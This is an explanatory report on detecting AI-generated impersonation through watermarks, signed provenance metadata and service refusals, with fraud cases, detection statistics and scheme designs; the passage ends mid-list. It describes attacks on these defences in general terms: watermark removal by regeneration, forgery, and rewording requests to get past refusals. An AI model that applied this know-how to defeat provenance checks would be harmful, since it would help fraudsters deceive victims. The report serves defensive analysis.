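# Watermarks, provenance metadata and refusals as defences against AI impersonation, and how well they hold up

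## Impersonation with AI and the three kinds of technical defence

Impersonation with AI is the use of generative software to pose as a real person or organisation. Voice-cloning programs imitate a speaker from a recording, image and video generators reproduce a face, and language models write messages in the name of a bank or a ministry. AI companies and standards bodies rely on three technical defences against it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content (in pixels, sound or word choice) that matching software can detect. Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. A refusal is when a service declines to generate something, such as the likeness (recognisable face, body or voice) of a person who has not agreed to it.

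In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would develop ways to tell users which audio and images were AI-generated. Google announced its image watermark, SynthID, the next month (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). Some of these voluntary commitments are becoming legal requirements in 2026.

### Where a defence could have acted

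In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received what looked like a WhatsApp message from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then received a phone call confirming the instruction, in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini told the finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank. This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources; both banks declined to comment. The sources said that roughly €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

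Technical defences could have been used at three points. When the fraudsters made the voice, the cloning service could have refused or run a consent check, which is meant to confirm that the person being copied has agreed. It could also have watermarked the audio. As the call passed through its network, the phone company could have searched the audio for that watermark. When Molesini answered, software on the phone could have run the same search and shown a warning. Reuters' sources did not name the cloning software, so it is unclear whether a defence was possible at the first point.

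Even perfect tools would not have covered every part of the fraud. The message in Messina's name was text, which a fraudster can type without any AI. An ordinary phone call has no file to carry signed metadata, and it leaves no audio to examine afterwards unless somebody records it. Ordinary banking practice limited the loss, as Fideuram noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad.

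The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, left more evidence to examine. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people. Recipients can keep a voicemail, so it would at least have been possible to search the recordings for a watermark. But the deception also relied heavily on the false display name, which no watermark could have exposed. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) cites an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

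Neither case is isolated. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces such activity back to 2023. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the bureau warned in October 2026 that scammers were cloning the voices of midterm candidates. The FBI's main advice to people who receive a suspicious call is to find a phone number for the supposed caller independently and ring it, which involves no media technology. It gave this advice in an earlier warning about the campaign against officials.

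### What each defence can establish

A watermark can establish that a particular generator was used. The company running the generator passes its output through an encoder, which makes changes too slight for people to notice. A detector, which in this report means software that looks for one particular watermark, can later check for those changes. Many watermarks also carry a payload, a string of bits that can identify the service or model behind the file. Gowal and colleagues report that the version of SynthID Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames with SynthID by 2025. A positive result doesn't show whether anyone meant to deceive, since a birthday joke and a fraud made with the same app carry the same watermark. A negative result shows even less, because the picture may be a photograph,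 may come from another company's generator, or may have lost its watermark.

Signed metadata can establish who vouches for a file. The main open standard is Content Credentials, written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera, an editing program or an AI service records how the file was made and signs that record with a secret cryptographic key. If anyone alters the signed record, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore ties an unaltered record to a key, but it doesn't show that the record is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) builds its analysis on this limit. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, and its own researchers acknowledge the limit in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026),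 where they write that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provenance, which is the history of a file, from authenticity, which is whether its content truthfully represents the world. It also argues that the current standard does not secure even provenance, a dispute that depends on the details of how signing works.

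A refusal can establish only that one service did not make the fake, and only that service can know this. A refused request produces no file, so the eventual victim has nothing to check. The impersonator may reword the request or go to a competitor. Refusals are therefore useful as prevention, because they make a fake harder to produce and may stop people unwilling to make the extra effort. Audits can measure how often services refuse and how seriously voice-cloning companies take consent.

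### Provenance is different from AI-content detection

People often confuse these defences with AI-content detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a machine made something. These detectors have no agreed signal to look for, so they base their estimates on artefacts, the statistical or visible traces that generators happen to leave. The FBI advises people to use the same method themselves by checking for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and lag in a caller's voice, but it concedes in the same notice that AI-generated content is now often difficult to identify.

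Gowal and colleagues call AI-content detectors generally less reliable than provenance methods, and add that even a perfect detector would not reveal which machine made an image, or whose machine it was. They also expect detection to get harder as generators improve. They have an interest in the comparison because they developed a watermark, but their point is sound, since better generators leave fewer accidental traces, whereas a watermark is added deliberately. However, a watermark detector works only if the maker of the generator cooperated, while an AI-content detector can at least be tried on a file from an unknown source.

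Provenance researchers also use fingerprinting, in which a service stores a compact summary of each file it generates and compares suspect files with the stored summaries. Young and colleagues judge it too error-prone and costly at scale for public verification, though useful to investigators who examine single files by hand.

### Errors and attacks

Two rates measure how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked files that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked files that it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true positive rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, or one wrong flag per thousand unwatermarked images.

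How low the false positive rate needs to be depends on how common watermarked files are. In a hypothetical example, a platform checks ten million images, of which 10,000 carry the watermark, using a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 9,500 watermarked images and about 9,990 unmarked ones, so more than half of its flags are false. If a million of the images carried the watermark, only about 1% of its flags would be false.

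These rates cover accidental errors, but an adversary can also cause errors on purpose, in either direction. Removal means changing watermarked content so that the detector no longer finds the watermark, which helps an impersonator pass off a fake as a real recording. Forgery means making a detector find a watermark in content that the marked service did not produce. Its use in impersonation is less obvious and possibly more harmful. For example, a politician caught on a genuine tape could have an AI company's watermark added to it and then dismiss the tape as synthetic. Young and colleagues call attacks that swap the apparent status of real and synthetic media "reversal" attacks. Defending only against removal can make forgery easier, because a detector tuned to find fainter traces of its watermark may also accept cruder forgeries.

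How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, for example by submitting files to a public checking page. With white-box access, the attacker has the watermarking model itself and can calculate which changes will make it give a wrong result. Some attackers have access between these two levels. An attacker who has the same image with and without its watermark can study the difference. One who can query a detector without limit can learn from its answers, which is why Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before any company opens its detector to the public. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make black-box attacks on SynthID too expensive to carry out at scale, and they consider a determined white-box attacker much harder to stop.

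### Four impersonators

A defence can look strong or useless depending on the kind of impersonator one has in mind. Four kinds cover most cases.

All three defences are working when a casual user asks a mainstream app for a fake and posts the result unaltered. The app may refuse, and if it doesn't, the file it produces has its watermark and metadata intact.

The editing user crops or screenshots the same output, adds a caption, or sends it through a chat app that compresses it. This user may not intend to hide anything. Metadata frequently disappears at this stage, and Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips it by accident. Watermark designers prepare for this user in particular. The SynthID team, for example, tests against 30 everyday changes, including rotations, filters and added text.

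A skilled attacker knows the watermark is there and tries to defeat it, or words requests to get past a refusal. One method is regeneration, in which another generative model redraws or rewrites the content and may remove the watermark. Whether a defence stops this attacker depends on what access they have and how much the attack costs.

The open-model user runs a freely available model on a private computer with no safeguards, and usually has no defences to attack. No company receives the request, so none can refuse it. The output has no signed metadata, and it has a watermark only if the model's developers built one in so deeply that the user cannot switch it off.

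Watermarks, provenance metadata and refusals all depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, so a defence can work against casual users and do nothing about people who use open models. A watermark detector's true positive rate therefore overstates the protection it gives, because researchers measure that rate only on watermarked files. The share of all fakes that a detector catches is roughly the share that came from watermarking services multiplied by its true positive rate. If 40% of the cloned voices in circulation came from such services and the detector found 95% of them, it would catch 38% of the total, and even a perfect detector would catch only 40%.

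Signing genuine recordings is one defence that can work even against impersonators who use open models. If the State Department signed every recording that Rubio made, a fake from any model would lack a valid signature. After the impersonation, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) asked the department whether it was working to adopt such authentication. The approach needs recipients who expect a signature and apps that display one, and Fideuram's chairman, who was on the telephone, had neither. Signing can also hurt honest people who lack the right equipment, and Young and colleagues worry that audiences will come to discredit authentic media without a provenance record.

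### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show how well the defences hold up, and each is useful for different questions. Mathematical results are the most general. A proof that attackers can remove any watermark of a certain type applies even to systems that nobody has built yet, provided its assumptions hold, but it may not show how much time or computing power removal takes.

The missing costs and success rates come from laboratory attacks. Each figure applies to one version of one watermark, under an attack and a level of access that the researchers chose. Seemingly minor choices can make a system look better than it is. Gowal and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations left out small rotations and common kinds of noise, or tested edits at a single fixed strength. Their own published comparison is also limited, because it covers the variant for outside partners rather than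 the one that marks images in Google's services, and the company that built the system ran the tests.

An audit tests products as the public uses them. Auditors ask real services for forbidden likenesses, or upload marked files to real platforms to see whether a label tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. This catches failures that laboratory tests would miss, such as a platform never checking for a working watermark. However, companies change their products without notice, so an audit's results may only describe the products at the time of testing. Auditors also usually behave like casual users with a little patience, so their failure to obtain a fake is weak evidence that a skilled attacker would fail.

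Real disputes, in which someone used a detector to argue that a picture or recording was fake, are the rarest evidence and the closest to the situations these defences are meant for. They show how journalists, officials and the accused treat a detector's result when it has consequences. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because only contested cases reach the news, and in many of them no one can independently establish whether the picture or recording was fake.

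## How watermarks are embedded in images, video and speech

Engineers can add a watermark to a finished image, which is called post-hoc watermarking, or build it into the process that generates the image. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image is a post-hoc system, and Gowal and colleagues described its design in October 2025.

### Adding a watermark to a finished image

SynthID-Image consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished image and a payload, and returns an almost identical image with a faint pattern in its pixels. The decoder takes any image and returns a detection score and a reading for each bit of the payload. The score is higher the more the image looks watermarked, and a detector combines the decoder with a threshold on this score. The decoder doesn't need the original image or the prompt, which someone checking a suspect picture usually doesn't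 have.

Nobody draws the pattern by hand. Engineers train the two networks together, and the pattern is whatever the encoder has learned to add and the decoder has learned to find. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder watermarks an image.
2. The training software applies a random edit, such as a crop or a change of colour, to the watermarked image and to an unwatermarked one.
3. The decoder scores both.
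4. The software adjusts both networks so that watermarked images score higher and unwatermarked ones lower, while keeping the watermark too faint to see.

In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and the decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, τ is the random edit, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where an answer of +1 means watermarked and −1 means not. The function d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Training for the payload uses a similar expression, with a penalty for each bit the decoder gets wrong.

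In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained small watermark readers with and without the random edits. After JPEG compression, the reader trained with edits got 90% of the bits right, while the one trained without them got 50%, which is no better than guessing. Cropping did not reduce the accuracy of either reader.

Compression is hard to include in training. The software adjusts the encoder by calculating how a small change in it would affect the decoder's output, and the rounding inside JPEG breaks that calculation. Fernandez and colleagues therefore run the real compression but ignore it when they calculate the adjustments. A more basic limitation is that training prepares a watermark mainly for the kinds of edit its designers thought to simulate, as Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*.

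Google chose a post-hoc design largely for practical reasons. The same encoder can mark the output of every image model the company has now or builds later, so one detector can cover them all. If each generator had its own built-in watermark, anyone checking a picture would need many detectors, or one trained to recognise every variety. Engineers can also update the watermark, or switch it off, without changing the generator. The encoder does slightly alter every picture and take time to run, but Gowal and colleagues aim to add less than a tenth to generation time.

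The team also found that no automatic measure of image quality could replace human judgement. During development, team members looked at an image with and without its watermark and guessed which was which. The team wanted the share of correct guesses to be within ten percentage points of chance. Outside raters saw one version at a time and reported any visible flaws, which is closer to what ordinary users experience. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures were among the hardest images to watermark invisibly.

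### The trade-off between quality, robustness and payload

Designers want a watermark that is invisible, survives editing and carries many bits, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. For example, JPEG compression saves space by discarding faint, fine detail that people are unlikely to miss, which is also the easiest place to hide a watermark. A stronger pattern survives compression better but is easier to see. Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that rotating or cropping an image moves the pattern away from where the decoder looks for it, even though the pattern may be as strong as before.

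A longer payload leaves less of the image to carry each bit. In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) embedded payloads of different lengths in images of the same size, then distorted the images. On average, the detector read 99.6% of the bits correctly with a 64-bit payload, 97.2% with 256 bits, 87.7% with 1,024 and 73.0% with 4,096.

Even a small error rate per bit can spoil a long payload. The version of SynthID for outside partners has a 136-bit payload. If a decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would read the whole payload correctly only about a quarter of the time. Designers can add redundant bits so that the decoder can recover the payload despite a few errors, but these leave less room for other information.

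Gowal and colleagues treat detection and payload reading as separate problems. Many other systems have no detection score. They read the payload and flag the file if enough bits match the expected payload. This works when every file carries the same known payload. It is less suitable for Google, which uses the payload to tell apart different models and customers, and so may not know which payload to expect in a suspect file. With a separate score, the detector can report that SynthID is present even if editing has made the payload unreadable. It can also skip reading the payload when nobody needs it, which saves computation on a service that might scan much of the web.

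### Watermarking during generation

Most research on built-in image watermarks concerns latent diffusion models, such as the openly available Stable Diffusion. These models start from a grid of random numbers called noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's grid holds 16,384 numbers. A neural network removes the noise in steps, commonly 50, guided by the user's prompt. An image decoder (distinct from a watermark decoder) then turns the cleaned-up grid into pixels.

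Stable Signature builds watermarking into the generator's image decoder. Fernandez and colleagues first train a watermark encoder and reader together, much as Google does, and then discard the encoder. Next they fine-tune the image decoder until every picture it produces contains a chosen 48-bit signature that the reader can recover. The fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Watermarking then adds no time to generation, and users have no separate step to disable. In the original Stable Diffusion release, watermarking was a separate step that users could turn off by disabling one line of code.

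The weakness of this design is that each signature belongs to one copy of the image decoder, so a company that wants to tell a thousand customers apart has to fine-tune a thousand copies. Customers can also confuse the tracing by combining their models. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged two customers' models, the new model's pictures kept the bits on which the two signatures agreed and gave random readings for the rest.

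*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) changes the noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The method applies a Fourier transform to the noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then writes concentric rings into the low frequencies and reverses the transform, and the model generates a picture from the result as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, and measures how closely the Fourier transform of that estimate matches the rings. The estimate is good enough without the prompt, which is usually unknown by then. The rings help with rotated pictures because rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring looks the same after it has turned.

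Tree-Ring needs no training and adds nothing to the finished picture, so no unwatermarked original exists to compare it with. It mainly changes the layout of the scene. Wen and colleagues measured a negligible effect on quality, but *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) reports lower quality and less variety, because the rings make the starting noise less random than the generator is designed for. Tree-Ring also carries little information. Wen and colleagues left open whether every user could have a unique pattern, and *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites later work showing that the detector has difficulty distinguishing different patterns.

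Gaussian Shading hides 256 bits in the starting noise while keeping each picture's noise looking random. Yang and colleagues copy each bit 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the grid. They encrypt the copies with a secret key so that they look like random zeros and ones. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number in the grid, negative for a zero and positive for a one. The size of the number is still drawn at random from the usual bell curve. Because the encrypted bits are zero half the time, the numbers as a whole follow the same bell curve as ordinary noise. To recover the 256 bits, the detector estimates the starting noise, converts the signs back to bits, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

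Yang and colleagues prove that this watermark is "performance-lossless", meaning that no efficient test can tell a watermarked picture from an ordinary one, because such a test could also tell the encrypted bits from truly random ones, which would break the cipher. But *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* notes that the proof covers only a single picture. If the operator encrypts the same payload in the same way every time, every picture starts from noise with the same pattern of signs. Each picture looks normal, but together they vary less than they should. The survey *SoK* (2024) makes the same criticism.

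The criticism applies to Gaussian Shading when it is used with a fixed key. According to *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), the secure way is to draw a new key, or a new one-time number to combine with the key, for every picture. The published code does this, but the original paper was unclear about it, and some researchers then tested the method with a fixed key. Fresh keys restore variety, but the operator has to keep track of them and work out which one fits a suspect picture. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) addresses this by placing a 32-bit seed in the picture, protected by an error-correcting code whose output looks random.

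Detecting a Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading watermark requires running the generator backwards. Only someone with the generator can do this, so outsiders have to ask its owner to check a picture. Both methods also restrict the choice of sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. Running the process backwards takes a lot of computation, which Gowal and colleagues consider a serious drawback because they expect detectors to run several orders of magnitude more often than encoders.

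### Marking video frame by frame

Google watermarks video by applying SynthID to the frames. The encoder has to wait until a still image is complete before marking it. A video has many more images to mark, but the delay need not be long, because the encoder can work on finished frames while the generator produces later ones.

Marking every frame gives a detector more chances to find the watermark, but it also creates more chances for a false positive. If a detector had a false positive rate of 0.1% per frame, its errors were independent and one flagged frame were enough to flag a clip, it would flag about 26% of unwatermarked ten-second clips with 300 frames. Real errors would not be independent because neighbouring frames look alike, but a video detector still needs a rule for combining its frame scores and a false positive rate measured on whole clips. Detection is harder still when only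 part of a video is generated. For example, a fraudster might insert a few synthetic seconds into real footage. Gowal and colleagues list this problem, which they call fractional watermarks, as future work.

Video compression is also harder to prepare for than JPEG. A codec, the software that compresses video, predicts each frame from its neighbours and stores mainly the differences. It also uses more data for some scenes than for others, so the same quality setting can damage one watermark much more than another. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that when the encoder stayed fixed and only the reader went on learning, training against a codec could make the reader worse at the same compression settings used in training. They conclude that the damage happens before the reader gets the image, so improving the reader cannot repair it.

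### Marking and locating short stretches of speech

Speech watermarks can use the same pair of networks. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents AudioSeal, a system from Meta that works on recordings with 16,000 samples (measurements of sound) per second. Its encoder uses a recording to produce a very quiet waveform of the same length, which the software adds to the recording. AudioSeal doesn't generate speech, so a voice-cloning service has to apply it to finished audio.

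People have trouble hearing a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and at a similar pitch. AudioSeal's training uses this to hide the watermark. It divides the recording into short windows and frequency bands, compares the loudness of the watermark with that of the speech in each, and penalises the encoder most where the watermark stands out. The watermark therefore follows the shape of the speech and sits mostly at the frequencies where the voice has most energy. This helps it survive filtering, because removing those frequencies also makes the speech hard to understand.

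AudioSeal differs from most image watermarks in giving every audio sample its own score between 0 and 1. San Roman and colleagues train the detector to do this on one-second clips in which parts of the watermark have been removed. In each clip, the software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. It restores the original unmarked sound in 40% of them, inserts silence in 20% and part of another recording in 20%, and leaves the rest unchanged. The detector has to label every sample correctly, so it learns where the watermark starts and stops. The software then applies an edit such as echo, noise or a change of speed, so that the watermark also survives ordinary processing.

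Locating the watermark is useful because changing a few words can reverse the meaning of a speech, and a test of the whole file can miss such a short edit. By default, AudioSeal flags a recording if its average score is above 0.5. If one second of a ten-second recording is a watermarked clone, even a perfect detector gives an average of only 0.1, so the recording is not flagged. The scores for each moment would still show the watermarked second.

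Detection speed matters too, particularly for a phone company that wants to check calls as they happen. An earlier system, WavMark, hides its message in one-second blocks. Its detector has to search for the start of a block by trying a new position every twentieth of a second, and the search takes longest when there is no watermark to find. AudioSeal's detector goes through the recording once, and San Roman and colleagues measured it as 485 times faster than WavMark's on unwatermarked audio. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit payload that identifies the model that made the audio. The detector reads the payload only from the samples it has flagged, then picks the closest match from a list of known payloads.

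### Deciding whether a watermark is present

A decoder's output is rarely perfect, so systems that detect a watermark by matching payload bits usually flag a file if at least a certain number of bits match the expected payload. The false positive rate is easy to calculate if each bit read from an unwatermarked file has an independent 50% chance of matching.

A 32-bit payload has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible readings. Exactly one matches in all 32 bits, 32 match in 31, 496 in 30, 4,960 in 29 and 35,960 in 28. If the detector requires 28 or more matches, 41,449 readings would trigger it, for a false positive rate of 41,449/2³², or about 1 in 100,000. Requiring only 26 matches would let the detector tolerate more damage from editing, but would raise the false positive rate to about 1 in 3,700. Requiring more than 28 matches, instead of 28 or more, would give a rate of about 1 in 780,000.

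The false positive rate also rises with the number of payloads the detector compares. If a service gives each of 1,000 customers a different 32-bit payload and accepts a file when at least 28 bits match any one of them, almost 1% of unwatermarked files will appear to come from a customer. A service therefore needs a stricter threshold to trace users than to detect its own output. For a false positive rate of one in a million, Fernandez and colleagues require 41 of 48 bits to match when there is one signature, and 44 when there are 1,000.

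In practice, some bits are biased towards 0 or 1 even in unwatermarked files, because a neural network reads them from the file's content, and ordinary photographs and recordings have a lot in common. Fernandez and colleagues found one bit in their first reader that came out as 1 for about 95% of unwatermarked images. San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's reader on 10,000 genuine speech clips and found that its readings leaned heavily towards 0. A payload made mostly of zeros would therefore match genuine speech far more often than the formula predicts. Even if each bit in the 32-bit example matched only 60% of the time instead of 50%, the false positive rate with 28 matches would be about 1 in 1,400, roughly 70 times the calculated rate.

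Fernandez and colleagues added a final step to their reader that removes most of the bias in the bits and most of the correlation between them. After this step, the most biased bit came out as 1 for 68% of images, and the false positive rate on 1.4 million ordinary photographs closely matched the formula. The formula can therefore work, but only if designers correct and check the reader in this way.

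Gowal and colleagues prefer a method that makes no assumption about coins. They collect a calibration set, a group of images that they didn't use in training and know to be unwatermarked, and run the decoder on all of them. When a suspect image x arrives, they compare its detection score with the scores in the set and calculate

p₀(x) = (1 + number of unwatermarked calibration images scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1),

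where n is the number of images in the set. This is a p-value, the probability that an unwatermarked image would score this high by chance. With 9,999 calibration images, of which four score as high as the suspect image, p₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the detector flags only images whose p₀ is at or below 0.1%, its false positive rate will be at most 0.1%.

That guarantee holds only if the calibration images resemble the unwatermarked images that the detector meets in use. A set of holiday photographs may be a poor guide to scanned documents or compressed screenshots. The set also has to be large, because the smallest possible value of p₀ is 1/(n + 1). A company that wants a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs at least 99,999 calibration images. Like any false positive rate, the guarantee covers only accidental errors. Engineers can, however, adjust the detector by changing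 the calibration set, without retraining the network.

A second p-value makes it possible for the detector to abstain. It uses a calibration set of watermarked images:

p₁(x) = (1 + number of watermarked calibration images scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1).

A low p₁ means that the image scores unusually low for a watermarked one. If p₀ is low and p₁ is not, the image is probably watermarked, and if p₁ is low and p₀ is not, it probably isn't. Sometimes the two values are inconclusive, for instance because heavy editing has left the score between the two groups. The detector can then decline to answer. Abstaining more often allows a company to keep both false alarms and missed watermarks rare among the answers it does give. The detector can also decline to choose a payload if several fit the readings. Gowal and colleagues say that the number of payloads that fit is often a good sign of tampering.

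An abstention reflects a watermark detector's uncertainty more accurately than a forced yes or no, but a journalist or a bank can easily misread it. Someone hoping to prove that a recording is genuine may treat "no answer" as "no watermark".

### Updates, leaks and open models

A company can replace its decoder at any time, and the new version will work on old files. Replacing the encoder is harder because pictures that people have already downloaded and shared keep the old watermark. If researchers discover that an encoder's patterns are so similar from one picture to the next that they are easy to copy, the company can fix the encoder for future pictures, but it must still detect the old watermark in existing ones. Gowal and colleagues expect several versions to be in use at once, which takes more computing power, complicates decisions and leaves old weaknesses open to attack.

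They therefore try to build defences into the encoder from the start. Training makes the pattern depend on the picture, so that copying it from one image to another is less likely to work. They also recommend that the same prompt and random seed always give exactly the same watermarked picture. Otherwise an attacker could generate the picture repeatedly and compare the copies to isolate the watermark. To guard against forgery, they suggest counting a picture as Google's only if it carries the watermark and also matches a stored fingerprint of something Google generated.

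How much an attacker can learn depends on who has access to the encoder and decoder. When Google keeps both inside the company, outsiders never see the same picture with and without its watermark. If it offers the encoder as a service, business customers can get both versions. If outsiders can use the decoder, as Google has allowed trusted testers to do, they can check whether the watermark is still detected after they alter a picture, though Google can limit the number of attempts.

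Publishing the watermark networks themselves removes these limits, as the attacker then has white-box access. Gowal and colleagues regard removal as particularly easy in that case and think designers should worry more about forgery, which they can make harder by deriving payloads from a private key. San Roman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for speech. They consider it safe to publish the code used to train AudioSeal, but argue that a company must keep the weights of its own detector secret. (Weights are the numbers that a neural network has learned.)

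Anyone who runs an image generator from published weights can leave out a post-hoc encoder. They also choose the starting noise, so they can leave out Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading just as easily. Publishing the weights also helps forgers, who can then run the generator backwards. Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover the starting noise of an innocent user's picture and generate harmful content from it, which the detector would then trace to that user. They advise operators to keep the generator private.

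Stable Signature is better suited to open release, because its watermark is in the weights that the user needs to make a picture. Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the watermark by fine-tuning the image decoder again, but could not easily do so without visibly damaging the pictures. This protection depends on keeping the unwatermarked decoder private, though, since anyone who has it can erase the watermark with little loss of quality.

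## How watermarks are embedded in text

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI put the watermark into the language model's choice of words as it writes. Software can also watermark finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting special characters, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that this can leave noticeable artefacts.

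### How a secret key can influence word choice

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more of them. At each step the model gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. Normally the software uses an arbitrary random number to choose between the likely words. With a watermark, it calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, using a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number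 and always gives the same number for the same input. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that randomly divides the vocabulary. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list". The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws a token as usual.

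Setting δ to 2 multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by about 7.4. If a green and a red token are the only candidates and are equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red one starts at 99.9%, the green one's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the model still almost always writes the obvious word. A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens, which could stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

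The detector needs the text and the rule for making the lists, but not the language model. It counts the green tokens, G, among the total, T, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number.

In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is about 6.5, which is very strong evidence of a watermark. If someone then rewrites the passage at the same length and only 62 tokens are green, z falls to about 2.0. About one in 40 unwatermarked passages would score that high, so the result is too weak to act on at a strict threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z threshold of 4, with a nominal false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A passage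 of this length would need 75 green tokens to pass it.

Replacing one token can weaken the watermark at two positions, because the new token may be red and it also changes the green list for the next token. Even so, an editor has to change much of a long text to hide the watermark. For the version that bans red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that z would still be about 6.3 after an editor changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible.

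They also generated about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The detector found the watermark in 98.4% of them at a threshold of 4. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

The nominal false positive rate is only approximate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores produce more false positives in practice than expected. In the 200-token example, an exact calculation gives a 6 in 100,000 chance of 75 or more green tokens, about twice the nominal rate. Repetition can raise the false positive rate further. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

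### The Gumbel method

The green-list scheme changes how often the model uses each word, even when averaged over all possible lists. Suppose a model has two candidates, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each is equally likely to be green or red. With δ = 2, the first would appear only about 83% of the time on average.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this, which Anthropic dates to 2022. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe it, the software uses the key to calculate a noise value Z for every token w, and picks the token with the largest value of

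log p(w) + Z(w).

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and noise of 0.37, while "grey" has a probability of 40% and noise of 0.67. Adding the noise to the natural logarithm of each probability gives about −0.14 for "overcast" and −0.25 for "grey", so the software writes "overcast", which has the higher total. Over many draws with different noise values, it writes "grey" 40% of the time. The detector recalculates the noise for the words in a text. In watermarked text those values are higher than chance would explain, because high noise made the words more likely to be chosen.

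The drawback is that a user who enters the same prompt twice tends to get the same answer, because the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate it with three rounds:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key to get a random seed.
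2. Three scoring functions use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
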